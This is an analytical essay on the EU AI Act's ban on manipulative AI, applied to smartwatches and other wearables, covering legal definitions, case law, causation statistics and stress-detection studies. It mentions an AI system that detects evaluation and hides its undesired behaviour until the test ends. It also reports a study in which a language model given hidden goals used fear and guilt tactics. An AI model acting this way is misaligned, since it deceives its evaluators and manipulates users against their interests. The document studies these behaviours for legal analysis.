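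Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A watch might tell a calm man that his stress is dangerously high and then sell him a relaxation course. He notices the message, knows that the watch measures his pulse and thinks he understands why the offer has come. Neither the narrow nor the broad definition of "subliminal" describes the problem well, because the content of the message misleads him. The information does not have to be false. The Commission points to consumer case law in which accurate information misled people because of how the seller presented it. An app might mislead in the same way if it displayed a real but trivial dip in a recovery score in red beside a "buy" button.

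The Commission accepts that a generative AI system that occasionally invents facts may not be using a deceptive technique, particularly if its provider has explained its limitations and built in safeguards. But it adds the condition that the system should not be intended for, or used in, sensitive contexts such as health, where serious consequences are likely. The maker of an AI health coach on a wearable therefore has less room for error than the maker of an AI that suggests recipes. A system can also deceive the people who test it. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards.

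### Rival accounts of manipulation

In everyday speech and in philosophy, "manipulation" covers more conduct than the Act prohibits. In an influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence. To manipulate people is to influence their decisions intentionally and covertly by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

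This account distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which restricts the options until only one makes sense but usually with the victim's knowledge. Deception is a form of manipulation, since planting a false belief is one way to steer someone covertly. Nudges, which change how choices are presented without removing any, may or may not be manipulative. Susser and colleagues do not regard a nutrition label as manipulative, but they think placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because the placement works outside people's awareness and exploits a bias. They add that manipulation may still be justified if it does enough good.

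On their account, offers timed to a user's pulse would clearly be manipulation as long as someone intended the timing to stay hidden. They discuss a similar case from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported that Facebook could detect from teenagers' online activity when they felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts. A watch could try to detect these feelings from a teenager's pulse, without waiting for the teenager to post anything.

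The Act is narrower than Susser and colleagues' account because it requires significant harm. It is also broader, because it covers effects that nobody intended and techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Susser and colleagues doubt that open temptation or guilt-tripping is really manipulation, because people who know about an influence can take it into account. That seems too optimistic about someone trying to give up cigarettes. A watch could display a message saying it had detected a craving, along with a discount on tobacco, and the message might do little to weaken the craving.

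*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy must test whether it does. Whether or not this is right as philosophy, it fits the structure of the ban, because an authority that shows a covert technique was used must separately establish that the wearer's decision was impaired.

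Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, focuses on systems that keep adjusting rather than on single messages. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows every vehicle, ambulances included. Google Maps leaves the driver free to ignore its route, but when she does, it suggests another from her new position. Yeung calls such personalised, constantly updated nudges "hypernudges". They use feedback in three ways: the system adapts to the individual, sends data back to the company for other uses, and adapts to patterns across the population. A watch could thus apply to one wearer patterns found in thousands of others with similar sleep, and she could examine her own habits honestly and still not see the pattern the software was using.

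Yeung does not think good intentions are enough to justify a nudge. She describes one criticism that objects to nudges with illegitimate aims, and another that objects to exploiting people's cognitive weaknesses even for a legitimate aim, because this bypasses their capacity to reason. The distinction matters for wearables because manufacturers often sell them as a way to become healthier.

*Health as a Means Towards Profitable Ends* observes that commercial health apps often seek to influence what users buy as well as how they live, and that they merge health advice with commercial content in ways that are hard to detect. An app that uses a recovery score to recommend rest one day and the company's own supplements the next may look like the same helpful service both times. In *Optimization of what?*, Sax (2021) analyses for-profit health apps as "manipulative digital environments", an approach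 that considers the design of the whole app and what the company is optimising. His dissertation, *Between Empowerment and Manipulation* (2021), develops an ethical framework for judging such apps and uses it to reinterpret the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which he thinks has an important role in dealing with them.

A wearer may also not know the system's aim. She could notice every prompt, know that it was timed to her pulse and see that it had changed her behaviour, and still not know that the system's aim was to make sales. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from that person. The paper is about conversations with language models, and it cites recent work in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs while giving everyday advice.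 Its definition fits a health coach with something to sell at least as well as it fits a chatbot. The broad definition of "subliminal" might also cover this case, since someone who does not know a system's aim arguably does not know how its influence works, but Bermúdez and colleagues do not mention hidden aims separately.

### The criticism of the Act's terms

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue that the drafters left their central terms too vague to apply. They were commenting on Parliament's amendments of June 2023, but the final Act still defines none of the three techniques. They would adopt the broad definition of "subliminal" and identify purposeful manipulation by the incentives, intent and covertness that Carroll and colleagues describe. They treat covertness as a good indicator rather than a requirement, because a guilt trip can be manipulative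 even when its target recognises it. On this point, the Act is closer to their view than to the hidden-influence account.

Their other main criticism concerns the word "behaviour". A system can change what people like or want without immediately changing what they do. Franklin and colleagues fear that a system will fall outside the ban if it distorts a preference now and the harmful behaviour follows much later, so they want the Act to cover the distortion of preferences explicitly. For example, a year of badges from a running watch might make its owner care so much about an unbroken streak that she runs while injured, even though no single badge distorted her decisions very much.

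The European Commission has since moved closer to the position of Franklin and colleagues. It counts effects on the formation of opinions and beliefs as part of material distortion, and it does not require the harm to be immediate. Its account of an "informed decision", which resembles theirs, requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". A wearer who does not know that her pulse determines when offers arrive lacks some of this knowledge. But a changed preference must still lead to a changed decision before the ban applies, so the Commission has not fully accepted their argument.

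### Would a broad definition ban coaching and advertising?

The broad definition of a subliminal technique seems to cover nearly all skilful influence, which makes it not much use. A good running coach watches for the moment when an athlete is tired but still willing and chooses his words to suit, and the athlete may never realise that he chose the moment. Advertisers, too, rarely explain why an advert works. An AI system that did the same would seem to use a subliminal technique under this definition. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty about proposals to treat all intentional influence by AI as manipulation. For example, software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn has, and needs, an incentive to change their beliefs.

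Bermúdez and colleagues give three replies. First, many AI systems, such as those that compress video, do not affect people's decisions in any relevant way. Second, they understand a "technique" as a procedure that predictably produces its result, so a feature that leaves a few users unaware by chance does not count. Neither reply covers a coaching app that times every prompt by pulse, since it influences decisions predictably and by design. Their third reply, the only one that could cover the app, is that the ban's conditions on distortion and harm leave harmless uses of subliminal techniques lawful.

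Because the ban requires significant harm, it shouldn't make ordinary coaching illegal. An app that secretly picks the best moment to suggest a walk is lawful even if its method is subliminal. The European Commission reaches the same result for a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. The harm requirement does less to address concerns about paperwork. Bermúdez and colleagues recommend that designers ask whether the system predictably affects decisions, whether users are likely to be unaware of the influence, whether it impairs their ability to act on their own values and, if so, whom it might harm. Designers would then have to keep monitoring the system. For a company that adapts every notification to every customer, this could be a lot of work. Huawei, which sells smartwatches, funded the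 paper by Bermúdez and colleagues.

Another difference between the coach and the app is that the athlete can ask the coach why he spoke up just then. A wearer usually has nobody to ask, and the algorithms behind most commercial stress scores are secret. The hidden-influence account helps to explain this difference. If an influence is covert only when people could not easily find out about it, a manufacturer could make its app less covert by attaching a short explanation to each prompt, such as "We sent this now because your pulse suggests you are stressed." The explanation would have to be true and include any commercial reason for the prompt.

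Under Recital 29 of the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, including advertising, should not be treated as harmful manipulation in themselves. The Commission applies this to AI that personalises adverts by user preference, provided that it does not use one of the three techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in the ways that Article 5 prohibits. This exception does not help much with a borderline advert, because one must first decide whether Article 5 prohibits the advert to know whether the exception applies.

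### Where lawful persuasion ends

The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion mainly by openness. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the person is told what the system aims to do and how it works, receives relevant and accurate information, and remains able to evaluate it. Manipulation is usually covert and often exploits psychological weaknesses. The Future of Privacy Forum infers that a transparent system may appeal to emotion if its information is accurate. A watch that displays a photograph of the wearer's children when he is about to skip his medication would probably count as lawful persuasion, at least if he chose the photograph and knew what it was for.

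The Commission's guidelines contrast two examples of reading emotions. In the first, which the Commission calls persuasion, a company analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to improve its support. In the second, which it calls manipulation to the detriment of consumers, an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are more likely to buy.

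The advertising example could almost describe a watch, but it combines secrecy, timing and a higher price, and the Commission does not explain whether all three are necessary. If the price stays the same, the influence is just as covert and the consumer may still buy something she would otherwise have refused, so the technique looks manipulative even though she loses less. If the seller openly announces that it reads emotions to time its offers, the case becomes much closer to persuasion, unless she is one of the people who cannot resist even when they know. A seller that charges everyone more after ten in the evening, without reading anyone's emotions, may be exploiting tiredness in general but has not singled her out. Secrecy about the link between her state and the offer therefore seems to matter most, and the higher price is mainly evidence of whose interests the system serves.

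The Commission also considers who benefits. Manipulation "often" benefits the manipulator at the person's expense, while persuasion aligns the interests of both sides. This works better as a clue than as a test, because every seller hopes to profit, and a sleep coach that covertly pushed people towards earlier bedtimes might benefit them without respecting their choices. Complying with other laws, such as the duty to be transparent about personal data, makes a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion but does not guarantee it.

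The hidden emotion reader might still escape the ban, since one overpriced dinner is unlikely to count as significant harm.

### Does consent make a difference?

The manipulation ban does not mention consent, but the European Commission takes it into account. According to the Commission, an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster is not manipulative if it operates transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. A provider therefore seems to be allowed to offer headphones that play barely audible vocabulary to learners, under the same conditions.

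Although the learner consented, she does not consciously hear the words, so the technique is still subliminal on the narrow definition. The ban lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones, so the technique is on the list even if it is not manipulative. On the broad definition, the answer depends on whether she must be aware of the influence as it happens. She knows in general that the system is influencing her, how it works and what it is meant to achieve, but she cannot identify a single instance. Consent probably matters more to the requirement of material distortion. If she understood what she was agreeing to, it is hard to argue that the system impaired her ability to make an informed decision. Her consent is then evidence that this requirement is not met, but a provider could not rely on it if the system also sold her things.

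Carroll and colleagues draw a similar line. They consider an influence persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully assent to it, but think "coercion" is the better word if people know about it and do not assent. They admit it is unclear whether people must know about the system's decisions, its training or merely its existence.

Under the medical exception in recital 29, the Commission accepts subliminal techniques in the psychological treatment of mental illness and in physical rehabilitation. Explicit consent is only one of several safeguards that a clinician applies in a setting with its own rules. Franklin and colleagues worried about the therapy exception in Parliament's draft because the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapeutics. Their concern applies to any app that uses the language of therapy without clinical supervision.

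Yeung gives the strongest reasons to doubt that a manufacturer's terms of use settle the matter for everyone else. She distinguishes a person's right to control her data from her right not to be deceived. Someone who agrees to have her data collected and processed has at most waived her right to control it. Deceiving her requires her specific consent to being deceived. By the same reasoning, a woman who lets a watch measure her pulse has not agreed to let it use that measurement to sell her a meal. Whether her agreement is valid under data protection law is a separate question.

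The wording of a disclosure also matters. Yeung imagines two notices from a social network that favours certain politicians. One mentions only that its algorithm serves the company's commercial success, and the other admits that the algorithm steers users towards those politicians. She considers the vague notice inadequate, but the specific one might produce what she calls "second order consent", in which people knowingly accept that the company will withhold certain information. For a watch, the vague version would be "We use your data to personalise your experience." The specific version would be closer to "We send you offers when your pulse suggests that you are stressed, because you are then more likely to buy."

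Even the specific notice may fail. Most people do not read such notices, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one meets would take 244 hours a year. Disclosure may also weaken the technique, but Bermúdez and colleagues cite evidence that nudges can keep working on people who know about them. In that case, a notice would make the influence open but no easier to resist.

Software that learns creates a further problem, because nobody can describe in advance a tactic that the software has yet to discover. Yeung makes a related point about Facebook's experiment on nearly 700,000 users, in which the company altered their news feeds to see whether emotions would spread. Facebook argued that users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung doubts that the company had foreseen the experiment when it wrote those terms, and notes that it could have told users beforehand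 and let them opt out. A watch manufacturer could do the same whenever its system began to use a new signal or serve a new purpose. It could also set limits in advance, such as never using stress readings for sales, and design the software to enforce them.

Wearers can consent only for themselves. A lorry driver might knowingly choose a headband that uses imperceptible sounds to keep him driving through the night. If he understands the effects, his decision to drive may count as informed, and the case could fall outside the ban even though other road users bear much of the risk. An authority could answer that even if he consented in the afternoon, he may not have been able to make an informed decision at three in the morning, when the sounds were affecting him and he was too tired to judge whether to stop.

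## How much harm is required, and how is it shown?

The third of the manipulation ban's four conditions is material distortion, which covers whether the lorry driver could still make an informed decision at three in the morning. The fourth is significant harm. A company can use a covert technique on every customer without breaching the ban if the technique changes no decisions, or if the decisions it changes cause little harm.

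### Material distortion

A technique materially distorts behaviour only if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A watch that misleads a man about his stress level to sell him something does not meet this test if he doesn't buy it. Nor does honest, clearly explained advice that changes his mind, because it does not impair his judgement.

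The European Commission looks for a substantial effect on behaviour and describes appreciable impairment as a "substantially reduced ability" to make informed and autonomous decisions. Franklin and colleagues would count a decision as informed only if, among other things, nobody had manipulated the person, so proof of manipulation would also prove that the decision was uninformed. The Commission's definition does not include this condition, so an authority must show separately how the technique affected the wearer's judgement.

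The Commission draws on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive for its standard of proof. Under that directive, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it did. The same applies to AI: the effects need not have fully materialised, but there must be "sufficient indication" that they are likely, based on scientific knowledge and what is known about the system's real-life impact.

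On the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(a), the ban can apply even if nobody has actually decided differently. A manufacturer could object that the article puts "reasonably likely" before the harm and not before the changed decision, but the Commission's reading fits the rest of the clause better. The ban also covers techniques that merely have the objective of distorting behaviour, and it applies as soon as a company markets a system, when the system may not yet have influenced anyone.

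### The average person after *Compass Banca*

To assess how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, authorities start from the directive's average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They judge the typical reaction themselves, with the help of behavioural research. The Commission stresses that this test is not statistical, so they do not have to prove that a technique affected a certain percentage of people.

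In November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how rational this average person is. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) describes the dispute. An Italian bank offered borrowers insurance against risks unrelated to their loans. The insurance was optional, but Italy's competition authority found that customers widely saw it and the loan as one inseparable offer because of how the bank framed them. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts. It rejected the bank's alternative proposals and fined the bank €4.7 million in 2019.

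An Italian court asked whether the law should stop treating the average consumer as the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The Court of Justice replied that the average consumer is only reasonably informed and observant, and that cognitive biases can impair their decisions. However, a bias alone does not make a practice unfair, and national courts must find it "duly established" that the practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation. According to IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), a summary of the judgment, selling a loan and insurance together is not unfair in all circumstances, even if it is likely to create a framing bias.

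If authorities apply the same reasoning to wearables, they will need evidence about the offers a particular watch sent and the conditions in which its wearers received them. General research showing that tired people make poor choices will not be enough. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently. The threshold may also be stricter than the Commission's "likely" standard. The two are compatible if an authority must show only that the practice was likely to distort decisions in that setting, but the judgment could also be read as requiring more.

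The Court also confirmed that a practice is not unfair if it misleads only people who are less careful than average. A watch manufacturer could therefore argue that a typical wearer would have ignored its offers. The best answer is to define the group as the people the software targets. If it sends offers only to people who have slept badly, the average member of the group is tired. For highly tailored manipulation, the Commission also allows an assessment of the effect on one individual. This avoids the average-person test, but a cue's effect on one individual is harder to prove than its effect on many.

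### Significant harm

The Act does not define significant harm either. *Significant Harm in EU Law*, a workshop abstract about voice assistants, warns that this gives interpreters more discretion and increases legal uncertainty. The Commission recognises four main types:

- **Physical harm** includes injury, damage to health and damage to property. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally too minor.
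- **Psychological harm** affects mental health and emotional wellbeing. It may build up slowly and is harder to measure.
- **Financial and economic harm** include monetary loss, financial exclusion and economic instability. The Commission sets no minimum sum.

These harms can combine. In one of the Commission's examples, an addictive product causes anxiety, which then causes insomnia. A watch that had this effect might itself record the lost sleep.

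The Commission suggests judging whether harm is significant by its severity, the person's existing situation, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and how long the harm lasts. It derives these factors by analogy from other EU laws and cites two court judgments about protected nature sites. The person's situation matters because an €800 loss that is a nuisance to one wearer could leave another unable to pay the rent. Irreversible harm typically qualifies. Brief, reversible effects count for less "unless they occur frequently", an exception that matters for a device people wear every day. For example, a single night of poor sleep is trivial, but the harm may be significant if it happens five nights a week for a year.

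Authorities should also ask whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Suitable precautions include clear information, user controls, testing before release and compliance with other laws and industry standards. The Commission does not say that precautions always excuse a company whose product still causes serious harm.

Harm from outside causes that the company could neither foresee nor control does not count. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the company doesn't know about. The maker of a wearable may find it harder than the maker of a chatbot to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, because weeks of poor sleep and inactivity would appear in its own data.

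### A heart attack, a cigarette and a playlist

Three of the Commission's examples show how these factors work together. In the first, a company's wellbeing chatbot gives users tailored exercise advice. It exploits their individual vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water. Some users can be expected to follow the advice, and one might have a heart attack. The chatbot breaks the ban even if the company did not intend any of this, because it is capable of distorting behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the company has not taken appropriate precautions.

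The ban does not cover the second example, the stop-smoking chatbot, because the long-term benefits to users' health outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. The chatbot also promotes healthy habits without a hidden aim. If it steered users from cigarettes to an expensive supplement made by its owner, the Commission's reasoning would no longer apply.

The third example is an online music service that infers its users' emotions and recommends songs to match. Listening to music does not significantly harm users, and the service is lawful partly because it avoids playing too many depressing songs. A similar service on a smartwatch would be much harder to defend if it learned that sad users listen for longer and kept them sad.

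In the stop-smoking example, the person who bears the discomfort also gets the benefit. The Commission does not suggest that a coach may injure a few users if it improves the health of many others. Its wellbeing chatbot example suggests it may not, since there it is enough that "certain users" would follow the dangerous advice, even though the average user would presumably stop for water. The average-person test seems to matter less when the possible harm is as grave as a heart attack.

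### Ten thousand extra purchases

Suppose 1,000,000 people wear a watch that gives them a hidden cue and then offers them a loan that will ruin anyone who accepts it. With the cue, 30,000 people (3%) accept. Without it, 20,000 (2%) would have accepted, so the cue has caused a net increase of 10,000 ruinous loans.

Nobody can tell from these totals which borrowers would have refused without the cue. If the cue deterred no one, 20,000 of the 30,000 would have borrowed anyway, so a borrower chosen at random has a one in three chance of being someone whose decision it changed. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality (2013)* explains that it is never possible to observe both outcomes in the same person. Every borrower here received the cue, so no one can know what any one of them would have done without it.

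Statisticians call the chance that the cue made the difference for a particular borrower the probability of causation. If the two percentages come from a fair comparison, its minimum value depends on the risk ratio (RR), which is the share who borrow with the cue divided by the share who borrow without it:

probability of causation ≥ 1 − 1/RR

Here the ratio is 3% ÷ 2%, or 1.5, so the minimum is one third. The true figure may be higher, because a cue can also put people off. An odd vibration might make some wearers suspicious, and they might refuse a loan that they would otherwise have taken. The totals would look the same in all three of these cases:

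| People the cue deterred | People it turned into borrowers | Would have borrowed anyway | Share of the 30,000 borrowers it turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | One third |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | One half |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 0 | All |

The general formulas in *Probabilities of Causation (2013)* give the same range, from one third to all. The paper also notes that courts have often used a risk ratio above 2 as a criterion for legal responsibility. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects (2021)* explains why this threshold is attractive. If the risk more than doubles, the probability of causation must exceed 50%, which might satisfy a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities. To pass the threshold in the example, more than 4% of wearers would have to take the loan. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* stresses that a ratio below 2 only means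 one cannot be sure the probability exceeds 50%, so it does not prove that the cue probably made no difference.

An authority enforcing the ban can show harm more easily than a borrower suing for compensation. The article protects groups as well as individuals, and the Commission requires only a plausible or reasonably likely causal link. An authority could therefore rely on the 10,000 additional loans without identifying anyone who took one because of the cue. A borrower claiming damages under national law would usually have to prove what happened in their own case.

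The manufacturer could reply that harm was not "reasonably likely", because the cue added only one percentage point to each wearer's risk. But across a million people, it was almost certain to ruin thousands more borrowers, and the wellbeing chatbot shows that harm to some users can be enough. The manufacturer could also reply that 97% of wearers refused the loan, so the average wearer was unaffected. This argument is stronger, but the average-person test does not depend on percentages. The cue may have impaired most wearers' judgement to some extent while causing only a few of them to borrow.

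### What a randomised test could establish

The figures of 2% and 3% would be much less useful if they came from ordinary sales records. If the software sends its cue when wearers are tense, people who get the cue might borrow more often than others simply because they are tense. To measure the effect of the cue itself, the software would have to choose suitable moments as usual and then withhold the cue at random from half of the wearers. Companies often run such experiments, known as A/B tests, to improve their products.

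The number of wearers in the test matters. With 5,000 in each half, about 100 would borrow without the cue and 150 with it, a gap that chance would rarely produce. With 500 in each half, the numbers would be about 10 and 15, and chance could easily explain the difference. An outside researcher with a few hundred volunteers might therefore miss an effect that is obvious in the manufacturer's logs, though an authority may not be able to obtain those logs.

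The logs could also show whom the cue affected most. Suppose that 100,000 of the million wearers had slept badly, and that the cue raised the number of borrowers among them from 4,000 to 12,000, and among the other 900,000 from 16,000 to 18,000. The totals are the same as before, but the risk ratio for the tired wearers is 3, so the cue changed the decisions of at least two thirds of the tired borrowers, compared with at least one in nine of the other borrowers. A company can use sleep data to target a technique, and a tired borrower could use the same data to help prove that the technique worked.

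A test that compares a hidden cue with no cue does not show how the cue changed decisions. A third group could receive the same cue with an honest explanation of its purpose. If borrowing fell back to 2%, the effect probably depended on concealment, which would be good evidence that the hidden cue had impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. If borrowing stayed at 3%, the cue might be ordinary persuasion or something people cannot resist even when they know about it.

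*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows that such research can be done on a large scale. Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and then either talked to the model or read information cards. Both the model and the cards were one-sided, so the study measured the effect of conversation beyond that of a biased presentation. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but did not tell it to manipulate. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a small bonus.

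On public policy, 30.3% of the model's responses contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% when they had not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. An authority therefore cannot assume that more manipulative messages mean more distortion. The effects also varied by subject, and the results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so evidence from American wearers might not settle a case about European ones.

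This research cannot show significant harm, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used invented products and small sums. An authority could not order a test of ruinous loans either. It would have to rely on experiments the company had already run, or on safer measures, such as whether people open a loan offer. A company that had run a test would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable. Other companies might avoid testing for that reason, but the Commission lists prior testing among the precautions it expects, so not knowing the result would be a weak defence.

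### Is the threshold too high?

Critics of the harm requirement worry mainly about losses that are small but frequent, and about the loss of autonomy itself. Suppose a watch covertly persuades each wearer to buy three snacks a week at €4 each. A single purchase is trivial, but the annual total is €624 per person, or €624 million for a million wearers. The Commission treats both cumulative effects and the number of people affected as relevant, but insists that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". The best way to reconcile these statements is to add up each wearer's losses over time, and to let the number of victims make a harm more serious only if it is already significant for individuals. On that reading, a loss of €624 might be significant for a wearer with very little money, but probably not for most.

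Loss of autonomy is harder to fit into the ban. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish "process harm", which manipulation always causes because it bypasses a person's capacity to reason, from "outcome harm", which depends on what the person then believes or does. The Act bans manipulation only when it leads to sufficiently serious outcomes. *Beyond Accuracy (2025)* argues that this high threshold allows language models to distort people's judgement through plausible, misleading answers. The paper wrongly says that the ban covers only intentional manipulation, when an unintended effect is enough, but its objection to the harm threshold does not depend on that error. *Manipulation and the AI Act* predicts that significant harm will be difficult to prove for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the ban with data protection law, which restricts certain automated decisions that have a "significant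 effect" on people. It suggests that political profiling could have such an effect without causing significant harm.

In paragraph 57 of its guidelines, the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The size of the fines is not a convincing reason on its own, because authorities can impose much less for a minor breach. The stronger argument is that a ban takes a product off the market whatever the fine. Without a harm requirement, the ban could remove the stop-smoking chatbot along with the watch that sells loans, and companies unsure what was banned might abandon useful products.

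Consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so a company that avoids the ban may still be liable for the snack purchases. This makes the narrow ban easier to defend for small financial losses than for lost autonomy. A headset that covertly shifted its wearer's political opinions might cause no harm that an authority would call significant, and there would be no purchase to which consumer law could apply.

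## Can a device change behaviour through body signals?

In the earlier example, a woman's watch infers that she is tense, vibrates faintly and then displays an offer. This works as a sales technique only if the watch can identify moments when she is easier to influence, and if the vibration or the timing changes what she does. Hiding the influence is worth the legal risk only if open persuasion would sell less. Researchers have tested these conditions mostly one at a time, and mostly with devices meant to calm people. Their results also matter legally, because the European Commission lets authorities rely on scientific knowledge when judging whether a technique is likely to distort behaviour.

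### Stress detection in the laboratory

Some studies report that software can classify stress with near-perfect accuracy. The systematic review *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* includes two examples. In a 2020 study of 32 primary school teachers, models built by Can and colleagues identified stress levels with up to 94% accuracy from heart rate and 100% from skin conductance. Chen and Lee (2023) reached 95% to 99% with 30 students who solved Sudoku puzzles in noisy, closely monitored or comforting surroundings.

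Both samples were small, and each participant rated their stress only three times, once per situation. The software may therefore have learned to distinguish the situations, such as an exam and a rest, rather than recognise the feeling of stress. Can and colleagues also fitted their models to each person, which a manufacturer could do only if every customer supplied stress ratings. According to the review, their results may not generalise to other groups and settings.

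Even a detector that kept its accuracy outside the laboratory would often give false alerts, because most people are calm most of the time. Suppose that a woman is stressed during 100 of 1,000 half-hours, and that her watch correctly classifies 90% of both the stressed and the calm ones. It flags 90 stressed half-hours and 90 of the 900 calm ones, so half of its alerts are false.

### Stress detection in daily life

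The watches did much worse in a large comparison from daily life. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of a Garmin Vivosmart 4 with what students in the Netherlands reported about themselves. For 85 days, the students wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day, rating statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with the watch's average score over the surrounding half-hour, and each morning's sleep rating with the hours of sleep the watch had recorded.

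| What students rated | What the watch recorded | Students | Change in the watch's reading per point | Standardised link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score (0–100) | 730 | 0.49 points higher | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | "Body battery" energy score (0–100) | 781 | 1.55 points lower | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours slept | 709 | About 20 minutes longer | 0.26 |

The last column shows how much the watch's reading changes, in standard deviations, when a student's own rating rises by one standard deviation. Zero would mean no relationship, and the figure for stress is barely above zero. If a student went from the lowest stress rating to the highest, the watch's stress score would rise by only 3 points on average. Time of day made far more difference, with scores about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning.

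The link between the score and reported stress also varied between students. If it follows the bell curve that the statistical model assumes, the score fell as reported stress rose for roughly a third of them. The link remained weak in all 15 combinations of time window and delay that Siepe and colleagues tested.

Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. Excitement raises the pulse as distress does, so a score based on arousal can be high when someone is excited rather than distressed. People may also use the word "stress" for something that the body does not reliably show. Garmin does not publish its algorithm in enough detail for others to reproduce it. About 57% of scores fell between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, and the researchers speculate that the company may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed.

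The study measured the students' stress with only one question, and most of them usually reported little stress. It also excluded people with moderate or severe depression or any of several other mental health problems, so it cannot show how well the watch would detect severe distress.

Other comparisons are mixed. The review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* includes two of them. Van der Mee and colleagues found that Garmin's stress score rose with fairly intense positive moods but not with agitated negative ones, and Rosenbach and colleagues found that plain heart rate tracked self-reported stress better than Garmin's score did. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) concludes that the score does indicate mental stress, though less well than heart rate.

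A seller may not need to know how anyone feels, because software that learns from past purchases can link patterns in the pulse directly to spending without first labelling them as "stress". Siepe and colleagues think that in health research, sensor data may help to predict outcomes precisely because they contain information that people's own reports do not. Their findings therefore count against the claim that a watch can detect when its wearer feels stressed, but not against the possibility that its readings predict what the wearer will buy.

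Sleep is a better basis for targeting than stress. A company trying to reach tired customers would probably learn more from last night's recorded sleep than from the energy score. Even so, the ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in recorded sleep.

### A slow heartbeat on the wrist

Several devices send the body a signal by tapping the wrist in the rhythm of a slow heartbeat to try to calm the wearer. Two early examples came from Costa and co-authors. They tested the first, EmotionCheck, which tapped 60 times a minute, on 67 people who had to give a speech. According to *Boostmeup*, the project page for their later smartwatch system, 72 people took maths tests under pressure, and those who felt slow taps became less anxious, had higher heart rate variability and did better in the tests.

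Participants' beliefs about the taps could affect the result. *Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* (Zhao, Arora and colleagues, 2024) describes what researchers told participants in two earlier experiments. In the first, which appears to be the EmotionCheck study, they said the taps represented the participants' real heart rate. In the follow-up, apparently BoostMeUp, they said the taps might or might not represent it.

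The makers of doppel, a wristband that produces a double beat like a pulse, helped test it with a different cover story. Azevedo, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *The calming effect of a new wearable device*, told 52 people that the wristband measured blood pressure and that any vibration they felt was normal. The participants then had five minutes to prepare a speech about animal research, which all but one believed they would have to give. For 25 of them, the wristband beat about 20% more slowly than their resting heart rate. For the other 27, the experimenter switched it off after ten seconds.

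The group with the active wristband reported less anxiety afterwards. Their average was 38.1 on a scale from 20 to 80, compared with 47.0 in the other group, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations. Their skin conductance was also lower, by 0.54 standard deviations, but heart rate did not differ significantly between the groups.

The headline figure for anxiety probably overstates the effect. The active group's average was already 2.9 points lower before the task began, about a third of the final gap of 8.9 points. That initial difference could easily have been due to chance, but it is fairer to compare how much anxiety rose in each group, and that difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047). The experimenter also knew whose wristband was switched on, and four of the six authors worked for its manufacturer. Because the comparison group felt almost no vibration, the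 trial cannot show whether a slow heartbeat specifically calms people or any gentle, regular tapping would.

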